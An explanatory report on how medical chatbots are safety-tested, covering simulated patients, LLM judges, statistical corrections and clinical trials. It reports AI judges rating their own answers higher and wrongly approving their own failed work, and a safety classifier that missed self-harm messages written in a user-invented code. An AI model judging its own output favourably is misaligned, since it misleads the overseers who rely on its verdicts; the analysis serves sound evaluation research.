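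Some of the same differences appear in conversations about health. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared about 1,000 real chatbot conversations with simulated versions of the same tasks. Of the real conversations, 215 were about general health, mental health or nutrition. Across all topics, real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while one version of GPT-5.2 playing the user wrote 2,102. Simulated users generally revealed more about themselves and praised the chatbot more. Their apparent knowledge matched that of real users less closely in general health than in topics such as job applications.

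A simulated patient's knowledge can distort how it reacts to advice. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real conversations in which a chatbot had challenged or endorsed a user's belief, then used language models to write the user's next message. Real users objected after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. GPT-6 Luna objected 27.1% of the time in both cases. It objected mainly when another model judged the chatbot to be wrong, and it sometimes corrected the claim its character was supposed to believe. Claude Opus 5.5's objections varied between challenges and endorsements much as people's did, but were about twice as frequent.

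A simulated cataract patient that behaved like GPT-6 Luna would tend to accept correct advice to go to the eye clinic, while a real patient might resist because the clinic is two bus rides away. A designer can script that resistance, as Mittal and colleagues did, but must then decide how often and how stubbornly patients resist.

Cooperative simulated patients can also leave a safeguard untested. In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, experts rated a chatbot's messages to artificial users as highly safe, but none of the conversations activated its crisis protocol. Real users can be much harder to understand. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot whose maker employs several of the researchers. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours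 for self-harm, and Ash's separate safety classifier didn't react when the user later wrote only in the code. A simulated patient is unlikely to invent such a code unless a designer thinks of it first.

On this evidence, premise 3 holds for finding faults but not for measuring how often they occur. If a chatbot tells a simulated pregnant woman not to worry about a baby that has stopped moving normally, that is a fault as long as a real woman might have written the same messages. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because the simulated patient may have made the task too easy.

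### The proof regulators expect from computer models

Device makers already submit computer models as evidence. A company might calculate the stress on a stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, instead of testing every size in a laboratory. In 2018, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published V&V 40, a standard for judging such models that is named after verification and validation. Verification checks that the software calculates correctly, and validation compares its results with the real world. The FDA adopted much the same approach in guidance finalised in November 2023.

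The maker first states the question it wants to answer and the model's exact role in answering it. It then considers the model's influence (how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence) and the consequence of a wrong decision. The greater these are, the stronger the proof has to be. A company that uses a stress calculation only to choose which stent to test in the laboratory needs less proof than one that wants to skip the test.

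The FDA's guidance covers models that use physics or known mechanisms and excludes stand-alone machine-learning models, so it doesn't formally apply to simulated patients. But the FDA proposed similar reasoning in January 2025 for AI models that support decisions about drugs, and it asked about virtual patients in its 2026 discussion paper on generative AI. The table applies the guidance's reasoning to the cataract chatbot, using illustrative ratings.

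| Use of simulated patients | Influence on the decision | Consequence of a wrong decision | Proof the simulator would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| To find faults before a supervised study | Low | Limited, because a nurse reads every transcript | Clinicians find the conversations plausible |
| To support approval alongside a study with real patients | Medium | Patients could lose sight | The chatbot fails in similar ways with real patients, at least in common situations |
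| To replace that study | High | Patients could lose sight | Failure rates match for each serious hazard, in patients like the clinic's |

PatBot's tests are enough only for the first use. It would be very hard to prove that simulated patients could replace a study. In the invented clinic described earlier, a direct comparison would yield only about one wrongly reassured patient a year. A maker could compare more common events, such as patients correcting the summary, and argue that any match extends to emergencies. It could also ask former cataract patients to act out the emergency, although they wouldn't be frightened. Because results can change with the model that plays the patient, the maker would have to repeat the comparison whenever it replaced that model.

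In 2025 a UK expert working group set out considerations for using synthetic data in medical software. Lim and colleagues, who attribute this work to the MHRA, say its key principles are fidelity, representativeness and transparency, and present MATRIX as a way to apply them. They acknowledge that the group's work mainly concerns structured tables, such as rows of artificial patients with an age, a diagnosis and a blood pressure. A maker can check such a table by comparing its averages and correlations with those in real records, but conversations have no equally simple check.

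Liu and colleagues offer a starting point by comparing whole sets of real and simulated conversations on features such as length, feedback and personal disclosure. A chatbot's maker would also have to compare the chatbot's failures. Ufonia is well placed to do this because it already has recordings of real cataract calls. It could have PatBot play similar patients with the same version of the chatbot that made those calls, then count how often each failure occurs in the real and simulated calls.

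## How far a pass rate can be trusted

Premise 4 is that the judge and the sample yield a trustworthy failure rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest pass rate in MATRIX, at 69%, so the automated judge flagged a hazard in the other 31% of its conversations. Some of those flags were probably wrong, and the judge may have missed hazards in conversations it passed. A few hundred conversations may also be too few to measure the failure rate accurately.

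### How Lim and colleagues tested the judge

To test the judge, BehvJudge, Lim and colleagues needed conversations whose correct verdict was known. They had OpenAI's o1 model write 80 safe telephone dialogues, one for each combination of ten clinical uses and eight input types. o1 then rewrote each dialogue twice, each time inserting a hazard from the MATRIX list. This gave 160 hazardous dialogues, 12 of which the team edited by hand for clarity or logic.

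Six language models each served as the judge, marking all 240 dialogues five times. Ten UK clinicians with at least five years' experience marked 24 dialogues each (8 safe and 16 hazardous) by the same criteria, spending about five minutes on each.

Lim and colleagues report several measures of accuracy, three of which matter most here. Sensitivity is the share of hazardous conversations that the judge flags. Specificity is the share of safe conversations that it passes. Predictive value is the share of flagged conversations that are hazardous.

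| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Predictive value in this test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.999 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

In a typical run, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged all 160 hazardous dialogues and about 13 of the 80 safe ones. The clinicians raised about as many false alarms and missed about eight hazards. Lim and colleagues chose Gemini as their judge largely because it missed almost nothing. This makes sense for finding faults, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but can't follow up a hazard that nobody flagged. But false alarms matter as much as misses when measuring how often a chatbot fails, and GPT-4.1 would have done about as well for that.

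### The claim of expert-level detection

Lim and colleagues call this performance expert-level and write that the judge outperformed the clinicians. It did so on average, but the hazards may have been unusually easy to spot. The prompt for o1 named a hazard from the MATRIX list, and the judge then received the matching part of the list along with the dialogue. When a chatbot makes a mistake without being prompted to, the mistake may not match a listed hazard so clearly. It might tell our cataract patient to mention her flashing lights at her next appointment, which is neither clear reassurance nor clear advice to get urgent help.

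Judges can miss planted errors when nobody has told them what to look for. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, inserted single clinical errors into answers and had a language model mark the original and altered versions against the criteria of HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks. The scores often stayed the same. In one example, a hundredfold error in a dose made no visible difference. The criteria worked best when they named the relevant fact. In a separate test on pairs of true and false answers, the team removed the criteria that checked specific facts, and the share of tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. The people who wrote those benchmarks' criteria didn't know which errors Farrow and colleagues would insert, whereas MATRIX's judge had a list that included the planted hazard. Its sensitivity of 0.999 therefore applies to failures on the list and may be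 much lower for others.

The judge also sees only the transcript. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) tested how much this matters for AI agents that work in electronic health records. Ghafouri took correct records of an agent's work and made 416 faulty versions, each with one error, such as a skipped laboratory check. Six language models then judged the correct and faulty versions separately. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct versions and could not tell them from the faulty ones. When they also saw the agent's actions and the record system's responses, they flagged only 6% to 8% of the correct versions and caught most of the errors. If the cataract chatbot tells a patient that it has alerted a nurse, a judge that reads only the conversation can't check whether the alert went out.

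Automated judges may be particularly weak at detecting omissions. Ghafouri cites work by Fox and others on AI-written clinical notes, in which automated judges detected added or altered content but did little better than chance on missing content. The most dangerous failure in our cataract example is an omission, because the chatbot never tells the patient to get her eye examined. MATRIX's judge has an advantage in detecting omissions because it has a list of what the chatbot should have said.

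The comparison with clinicians is also weaker than the averages suggest. Lim and colleagues published case-by-case comparisons for each clinical use. In total, the judge was right and the clinician wrong in 17 dialogues, and the reverse was true in nine. If the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. Ten of the 17 were pre-operative and hernia dialogues. Each clinician marked the dialogues for one clinical use, so two people made all ten mistakes. In the other eight uses, the clinicians were ahead by nine to seven.

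With one clinician per dialogue, nobody can tell a careless mistake from a reasonable difference of opinion. When Farrow and colleagues asked pairs of clinical reviewers whether an inserted error would change a patient's diagnosis or treatment, the two reviewers agreed in only 69% of cases. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that future validation should use several clinicians per case and include real conversations.

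The validation also covered only part of the benchmark. It used eight input types. The later comparison of chatbots dropped two of them and added at least eight others, including small talk about politics and patients who correct the summary to something less worrying. So for more than half of the input types behind the published pass rates, the judge had not been validated. The validation did cover emergencies and corrections to something more worrying, which are the types that matter most to our patient.

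The judge appears to be about as good as one clinician at spotting listed hazards in artificial dialogues. This is useful because a clinician would need 175 hours to read all 2,100 conversations at five minutes each. This result doesn't establish how well the judge would do on real calls.

### The judge and the winner were the same model

Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the judge and the highest-scoring chatbot in MATRIX. *Play Favorites (2025)* points out that a judge may score its own answers highest because they are the best, so this result doesn't prove bias. To detect bias, researchers have to compare the judge's scores for its own answers with other judges' scores for the same answers.

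*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models as judges of their own and each other's answers. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model had written them. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places and, for GPT-5.6 Sol, by almost three. The bias shrank slightly when the researchers revealed the models' names, so the judges were probably responding more to a familiar style than to a name.

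The same eight models also played the doctor in 200 consultations with a simulated patient. The average bias was smaller there, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, but still clear. The study shows how the automated judges differ from one another. It can't yet show how far each is from a clinician's view, because physicians have not finished reviewing the answers.

MATRIX's judge marks each conversation as pass or fail, which seems to leave less room for bias than ranking rival answers side by side. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that yes-or-no criteria reduced bias but did not eliminate it. On coding tasks that a program could check, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly approve its own failed work as that of unrelated models, although 97% of its verdicts were correct. On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself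 roughly 4 extra points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B model gave itself nearly 11. Criteria about emergency referrals were among the most prone to this bias. Llama models showed no clear preference for themselves on HealthBench, so the bias has to be measured for each judge.

A small bias in the judge could explain Gemini's lead in MATRIX. Suppose Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both truly failed 24% of their conversations. If the judge wrongly failed 16% of Claude's safe conversations but only 9% of Gemini's, their pass rates would be the published 64% and 69%. Lim and colleagues report no verdicts from a second judge, so this bias can't be ruled out, though nothing in the paper shows that it occurred.

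Replacing Gemini with another of the six candidates wouldn't have solved the problem, since all six came from companies whose chatbots were also in the test. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among judges from different companies reduces but doesn't remove the bias. Lim and colleagues could check for the bias by having clinicians mark a random sample of conversations from each chatbot without knowing which chatbot produced them.

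### Correcting the failure rate

If a judge's error rates are known, anyone can correct for them. The judge's alarms come from two sources, the hazardous conversations that it catches and the safe ones that it wrongly flags. If F is the true failure rate, then

observed failure rate = F × sensitivity + (1 − F) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for F gives

F = (observed failure rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

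Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation (2026)* sets out the derivation for automated judges. It is the method that epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For Gemini 2.5 Pro in MATRIX, it gives

F = (0.31 + 0.84 − 1) / (0.999 + 0.84 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.839 ≈ 0.18

If the judge's error rates were the same as in the validation, the true failure rate was about 18%, and of the roughly 130 conversations the judge failed, about 75 contained a hazard and about 55 were false alarms. Lim and colleagues report only the uncorrected rates.

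The corrected figure is uncertain, mainly because the judge's specificity was estimated from only 80 safe dialogues. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the margin of error that accounts for both the test conversations and the validation dialogues. With MATRIX's figures, it gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 26% for the true failure rate. Even with a million test conversations, the interval would still be about 16 percentage points wide, because they would not make the estimate of the judge's false-alarm rate any more precise.

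Lee and colleagues also show how to divide a limited set of validation dialogues between safe and hazardous ones. When a chatbot passes most of its tests and the judge's errors are mostly false alarms, most of the validation dialogues should be safe. MATRIX's validation set had twice as many hazardous dialogues as safe ones, which suits testing whether the judge misses hazards but not estimating the failure rate.

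The same clinicians' time might have been better used marking the chatbots' own conversations. If reliable clinicians had marked 240 of Gemini's test conversations directly and found hazards in 18%, the margin of error would have been about ±5 percentage points, roughly half that of the corrected estimate. At five minutes per conversation, the marking would take 20 hours per chatbot. Lee and colleagues likewise tested seven judges on comparisons of everyday chatbot answers and found none accurate enough to beat direct human marking on precision, although one was accurate enough on an easier task.

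The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate in the benchmark as in the validation. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the effect of measuring a judge's error rates on one model's answers and applying them to another's. On a set of biology exam questions, one judge could barely tell Gemma 3 12B's right answers from its wrong ones, but did considerably better with Qwen 2.5 7B's. Using the same error rates for both models in such a case can make the worse one appear clearly better. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each model before trusting a corrected comparison. Lim and colleagues validated their judge on dialogues written by o1, which was not one of the five chatbots in the benchmark.

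A corrected rate below zero is impossible, and it is sometimes the first sign of a problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating? (2026)* applied the correction to product and film recommendations. For the film catalogue, specificity was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The correction also gives a negative rate in MATRIX, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed 7% of the conversations in which patients raised an inappropriate topic and the corrected rate is minus 11%. This could be due to chance, because there were only 30 such conversations. The judge may also raise fewer false alarms on this type of input, which the validation left out.

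### When hazards are rare, most alarms are false

In the validation set, 93% of the judge's alarms were correct. That figure depends on how common hazards are. Two thirds of the dialogues in the set contained a hazard, but hazards should be much rarer in real use.

Suppose a clinic runs the judge on 10,000 real conversations, of which 1 in 100 is hazardous. The judge flags nearly all of the 100 hazardous conversations, but also 16% of the 9,900 safe ones, which is 1,584. Only about 6% of its alarms are real, so a nurse would read about 17 flagged transcripts for each hazard she found. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same as before, and only the share of hazardous conversations has changed.

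A judge like this can still be useful because the nurse reads 1,684 transcripts instead of 10,000. If the judge is as sensitive on real calls as it was in testing, she misses almost no hazardous conversations. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, she would read only 483 transcripts, about 18% of them hazardous, but she would miss 13 of the 100 hazardous conversations. The better choice depends on how serious the hazards are and how much time the clinic has to read transcripts.

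The false alarms also limit the pass rate. With a specificity of 0.84, a flawless chatbot would pass only about 84% of its conversations. A chatbot that failed 1 in 100 would pass 83.2%, and one that failed 1 in 1,000 would pass 83.9%. The second fails a tenth as often, but its score is less than one percentage point higher. An uncorrected pass rate from this judge can separate bad chatbots from mediocre ones, but not good ones from very good ones. Garcia and colleagues point out more generally that a judge's errors affect the score of the model it is judging. In safety-critical uses, they think automated judges should supplement human evaluation rather than replace it.

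### What 30 clean conversations can show

Even with a perfect judge, a test with no failures can't prove that a chatbot never fails. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with that result is the one that makes this probability 5%. Unless n is small, this rate is very close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three.

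In MATRIX, each chatbot had 30 conversations for each input type. If a chatbot handled all 30 emergencies correctly, its true failure rate could still be nearly 10%. A maker would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure to show that the failure happens less than once in 10,000 conversations. A single failure would raise the number needed to about 47,000.

The rule also applies to the judge. Its sensitivity of 0.999 is an average over five runs on the same 160 hazardous dialogues, and Gemini appears to have missed one hazard in one run. The repeated runs add no new hazards, and even a perfect result on 160 independent dialogues would be consistent with missing almost 2% of hazards.

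This uncertainty affects risk files. The hazard log described earlier gives a failure rate of 1 in 200, based on two failures in 400 test conversations, but the 95% upper limit is about 1 in 64. The new safeguard may therefore have cut the failure rate only to about a third of its earlier level, rather than a tenth.

Engineers who build flight-control software have faced this problem for decades. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli and software reliability specialists Littlewood and Strigini separately argued that testing alone can't demonstrate the extreme reliability such software needs. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini added that if the only evidence about a system is that it has run for some time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing.

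Chatbot makers have an easier task, because they can run 30,000 simulated conversations at a modest cost. But MATRIX's judge would wrongly flag about 4,800 of 30,000 safe conversations, and someone would have to check those before reporting no failures. The conversations would also have to be independent, so they couldn't be repeats of the same scenario.

### Why repeats count for less

MATRIX ran 30 conversations for each input type, three in each of ten clinical uses. A chatbot that doesn't connect floaters with a detaching retina will probably fail all three runs of the cataract emergency, and the second and third failures will add little to the first. If a chatbot passes all three, the repeats also reveal little about how it would handle a patient who described her symptoms differently.

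Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, a formula by Leslie Kish that *GYROval (2026)*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to AI testing:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ measures how alike the runs of one scenario are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different scenarios) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the number of independent conversations that would estimate the pass rate equally precisely.

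No one has published a figure for ρ for MATRIX, but *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy? (2026)* found a median of 0.744 for language models that write computer code. If clinical conversations were similar, three runs per scenario would give a design effect of about 2.5, and the 30 conversations would provide about as much information as 12 independent ones. Even if none of them failed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 22%, instead of 10%. In the coding study, which used five runs per problem, correct margins of error were about twice as wide as those calculated as if every run were independent.

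This applies when the aim is to predict performance on new problems of the same kind. If the aim is only to measure how a chatbot does on the benchmark's exact scenarios, repeating them is valuable because it averages out the variation between runs. A regulator needs to know how the chatbot will do with new patients, so a maker should spend most of its testing budget on new scenarios. *evalci (2026)*, a software library for comparing language models, calculates margins of error by resampling whole groups of related conversations instead of single ones.

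Gemini's five-point lead over Claude in MATRIX is uncertain even without this problem. If all 420 conversations per chatbot were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 1 point in Claude's favour to 11 in Gemini's. Repeats widen the interval, although comparing the two chatbots scenario by scenario could narrow it.

Adding scenarios can't remove errors that all the conversations share. One language model played every patient in the benchmark, and another judged every conversation. If the simulated patient describes symptoms too clearly, or the judge overlooks a certain kind of bad advice, 30,000 conversations will repeat the mistake and make a biased pass rate look precise.

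### From a pass rate to a risk

Even with an accurate judge and a large sample, the pass rate does not measure risk in real use, because the benchmark's designers decide how often each situation occurs. MATRIX gives every input type the same number of conversations, but real patients mostly answer the questions they are asked and only occasionally report an emergency.

The five chatbots in MATRIX mishandled an average of 82% of the emergencies that belonged to the follow-up in question. If 1 real call in 100 involved such an emergency, then

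0.01 × 0.82 = 0.0082

or about 8 calls in 1,000 would go wrong in this way. Correcting for the judge's false alarms lowers the 82% to about 79% and leaves the answer at about 8. Across all input types, the same chatbots failed 48% of their test conversations, a figure that would badly mislead a clinic whose calls are mostly routine.

To estimate injuries from the number of mishandled calls, a maker also needs the probability that a mishandled call leads to harm, which is the second half of ISO 14971's optional split, and a judgement of how severe that harm would be. In the invented clinic described earlier, a chatbot with a failure rate of 82% would mishandle about 16 of the 20 calls a year from patients with a detaching retina. If every failure were false reassurance, three in ten of those 16 patients, or about five a year, would lose sight in one eye. If every failure were a needless suggestion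 to call an ambulance, perhaps none of them would.

Working through the risk in this order also reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose the clinic wants fewer than 1 call in 10,000 to be a mishandled emergency. Testing a random mix of calls would take about 30,000 conversations without a failure. If the clinic knows from its records that 1 call in 100 is an emergency, the chatbot only has to mishandle fewer than 1 emergency in 100. Testing that would take about 300 independent emergency conversations without a failure, which clinicians could read in 25 hours without relying on an automated judge. The reduction depends on the clinic's count of emergencies, and the simulated patients would have to be as hard to understand as real ones.

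## Whether test results predict safety in use

Premise 5 is that chatbots that do better in tests cause less harm in use. Researchers could check this directly by giving each of several chatbots with known benchmark scores to a comparable group of patients and counting the injuries. If the higher-scoring chatbots caused fewer injuries, the premise would hold, and the results would also show how much a difference of a few benchmark points reduces injuries.

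A study like that would have to be very large because serious injuries are rare in routine care. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report on a trial of an AI tool with almost 10,000 patients in Kenya. They cite simulations suggesting that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. That figure is for comparing one tool with none, and ranking five chatbots would take more patients.

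Researchers have instead studied individual steps between a test score and a patient's health. Some have tested whether people get good advice from a model that can give the right answer. Others have tested whether clinicians who use AI make fewer mistakes or whether their patients recover more often. None of these results links a benchmark score to an injury rate, but together they give some idea of when success at one step leads to success at the next.

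### Good models, poor results with people

Bean and colleagues' comparison of real and simulated users was part of a larger experiment. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls it the largest user study of language models helping the public with medical decisions. According to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, 1,298 people in Britain took part, and the ten scenarios included a sudden severe headache and chest pain during pregnancy.

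Participants had to say what might be wrong and how urgently the person in the scenario needed care. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used their normal methods at home, such as a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
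|---|---|---|
| The models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| Control group | 47.0% | About the same as people using a model |

People who used a model did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and they did worse at naming a condition. A developer testing with simulated users would have missed this, since the simulated users named a relevant condition about 61% of the time. Exam-style benchmarks didn't predict the result either, according to Nature Asia's (2026) summary of the paper.

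GPT-4o, the best model, chose the right level of care in 64.7% of cases on its own, at least 20 percentage points more often than the people who used it. A developer who picked GPT-4o for its score would have greatly overestimated how often its users would choose correctly.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. Participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect facts, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Participants also didn't always use good advice. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of its conversations, roughly twice as often as its users included one in their final answers. In some of the conversations where the user left out a relevant condition that the model had mentioned, the model presumably listed several possibilities and the user picked the wrong one.

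The participants weren't ill or frightened. They were acting from a written description, so they couldn't check for a symptom it didn't mention. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing facts. But a more knowledgeable model would not necessarily fix the second problem, because it occurs after the model has named the right condition.

### The 52% of missed emergencies

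ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature that OpenAI launched on 7 January 2026, soon became the best-known example of a chatbot failing a safety test. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within four days, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. News reports focused on the finding that it had "under-triaged" about 52% of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than they needed.

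The team wrote 60 vignettes, two for each of 30 scenarios. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests. They then varied the patient's race and sex, whether someone had played the symptoms down or raised a false alarm, and whether the patient faced obstacles such as a lack of insurance. With 16 variants of each vignette, they collected 960 responses. Three doctors had set the correct answer on a four-point scale, from staying at home (A) to going to an emergency department immediately (D). For half the vignettes they accepted two neighbouring answers.

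The 52% is 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 come from just two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin). The chatbot under-triaged the patient in 28 of 32 asthma responses and 5 of 32 ketoacidosis responses. In all 33 errors, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and the chatbot recommended the emergency department in all 128 responses. Pooling the two sets gives 33 errors in 192 responses, or 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% is the chatbot's true failure rate, because with so few conditions the figure depends mostly on which ones the researchers chose.

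The pattern of errors is more informative than the percentage. The chatbot recognised emergencies that look dramatic from the start but missed ones where the danger was that the illness would get worse. In the asthma case, it identified the build-up of carbon dioxide as an early warning sign but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A chatbot could discount our cataract patient's flashes in the same way, because she can still see when she mentions them.

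The 65% over-triage rate sounds worse than it is. When the chatbot was too cautious with people who could have stayed at home, it mostly suggested a routine appointment, and it sent none of them to an emergency department.

The study also exposed a fault in a safeguard. One vignette described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner linking to a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette gave only the patient's symptoms, but in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results. Across 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared for only four. OpenAI can use these results regardless of the true rate of missed emergencies.

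### OpenAI's objection and a reanalysis

OpenAI objected to the method. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not to give a single verdict on a single message. It added that only a limited number of people had access and it was still working on safety before a wider release.

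The objection describes the test accurately. Each prompt required the chatbot to choose one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their test was, if anything, too easy, because real people leave symptoms out and misapply good advice. Bean and colleagues' results support that, but a chatbot that asks questions could recover some of the missing facts. A test made of single messages can't show which effect is larger.

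In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the result came from the test format. They gave six other models the 60 original vignettes, without the variations in race, sex and circumstances. They then changed the wording of the question and the form of the answer while keeping the medical facts the same.

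| Wording and answer | Answers in the accepted range, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage in the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, one letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's own style, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's own style, free text | 78.7% | 50% |

The free-text answers scored much worse on emergencies, but every answer marked wrong advised the patient to see a doctor the same day. Two language models converted the answers into letters, and they classed same-day care as C, the category for 24 to 48 hours. Whether the same-day advice was dangerous depends on how many hours the patient could safely wait. Also, 60% of the free-text answers made their advice on urgency depend on something the patient should check or report, which a test that stops after one message has no way to include.

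In a separate experiment on an asthma case the team wrote, the format had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in none of the letter-choice runs and all 25 free-text runs. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats. Free text improved some models' answers in this experiment and apparently worsened some in the other, so a tester can't correct for the format with a fixed adjustment.

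The reanalysis did not test ChatGPT Health because it was not available in the researchers' region. The tests used only single messages, so they do not settle OpenAI's main point about longer conversations. A doctor who checked a sample of the hardest answers often disagreed with the official answer key, so some apparent errors may be differences of medical opinion.

Other scenario tests give different figures. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared chatbots on questions about breathing problems and found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for doctors on triage scenarios and found that it leaned towards caution. These results don't show that the newer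 or more specialised products are safer than ChatGPT Health, because differences in the scenarios and marking may explain much of the gap.

This matters for premise 5 because an auditor could receive an honestly reported failure rate of either 17% or 50% for the same models on the same emergencies. Ramaswamy and colleagues found faults that OpenAI ought to investigate, but no one can tell from their percentage how many of ChatGPT Health's users would stay at home with an emergency.

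### Clinical officers in Nairobi

The largest studies in real care are of AI Consult, Penda Health's tool for clinicians, which isn't a chatbot. Penda runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who typically have a three-year diploma, see most patients. AI Consult runs GPT-4o in the background, checks the officer's notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge but can overrule.

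*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits in 15 clinics after Penda gave the tool to a random half of its officers. Doctors reviewed the notes from a sample of visits without knowing which officers had the tool, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the visits of officers who had it. OpenAI funded the study and employed several of its authors.

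Patients in both groups reported similar results. About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose officer had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Penda got no answer from about 60% of patients. The answers may also have reflected satisfaction more than health, since patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than patients who received only appropriate ones.

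Agweyu and colleagues then ran a stricter trial, published in 2026, in 16 Penda clinics. They randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool and followed patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the estimate favoured the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. The tool may therefore have a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely.

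As in the earlier study, the officers' work improved more clearly than their patients' health. Reviewers were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. Some benefits may have come after the trial's 14-day follow-up. A clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool prompted her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery, which could easily happen more than 14 days after the first visit.

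Neither study found that the tool's advice had injured anyone. In the trial, 27 patients were admitted to hospital and six died, and independent reviewers attributed none of these events to the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

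The more common problem was that officers did not follow good advice. They followed the advice fully in 195 of those 1,000 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officers' decision on whether to follow it was unjustified in 716 cases. In the earlier study, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after the tool had issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and a further check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues don't know whether the officer saw the alerts, because they did not appear reliably early in the rollout.

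Penda cut the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved from 35–40% to about 20% by making the software faster, coaching officers individually and showing them how they compared with colleagues. The initial share was about the same as among officers who couldn't see the alerts. Treatment errors fell by 4% in the first month, a difference that could be due to chance, and by 13% afterwards. The underlying model was GPT-4o throughout, so no benchmark of the model could have predicted the change.

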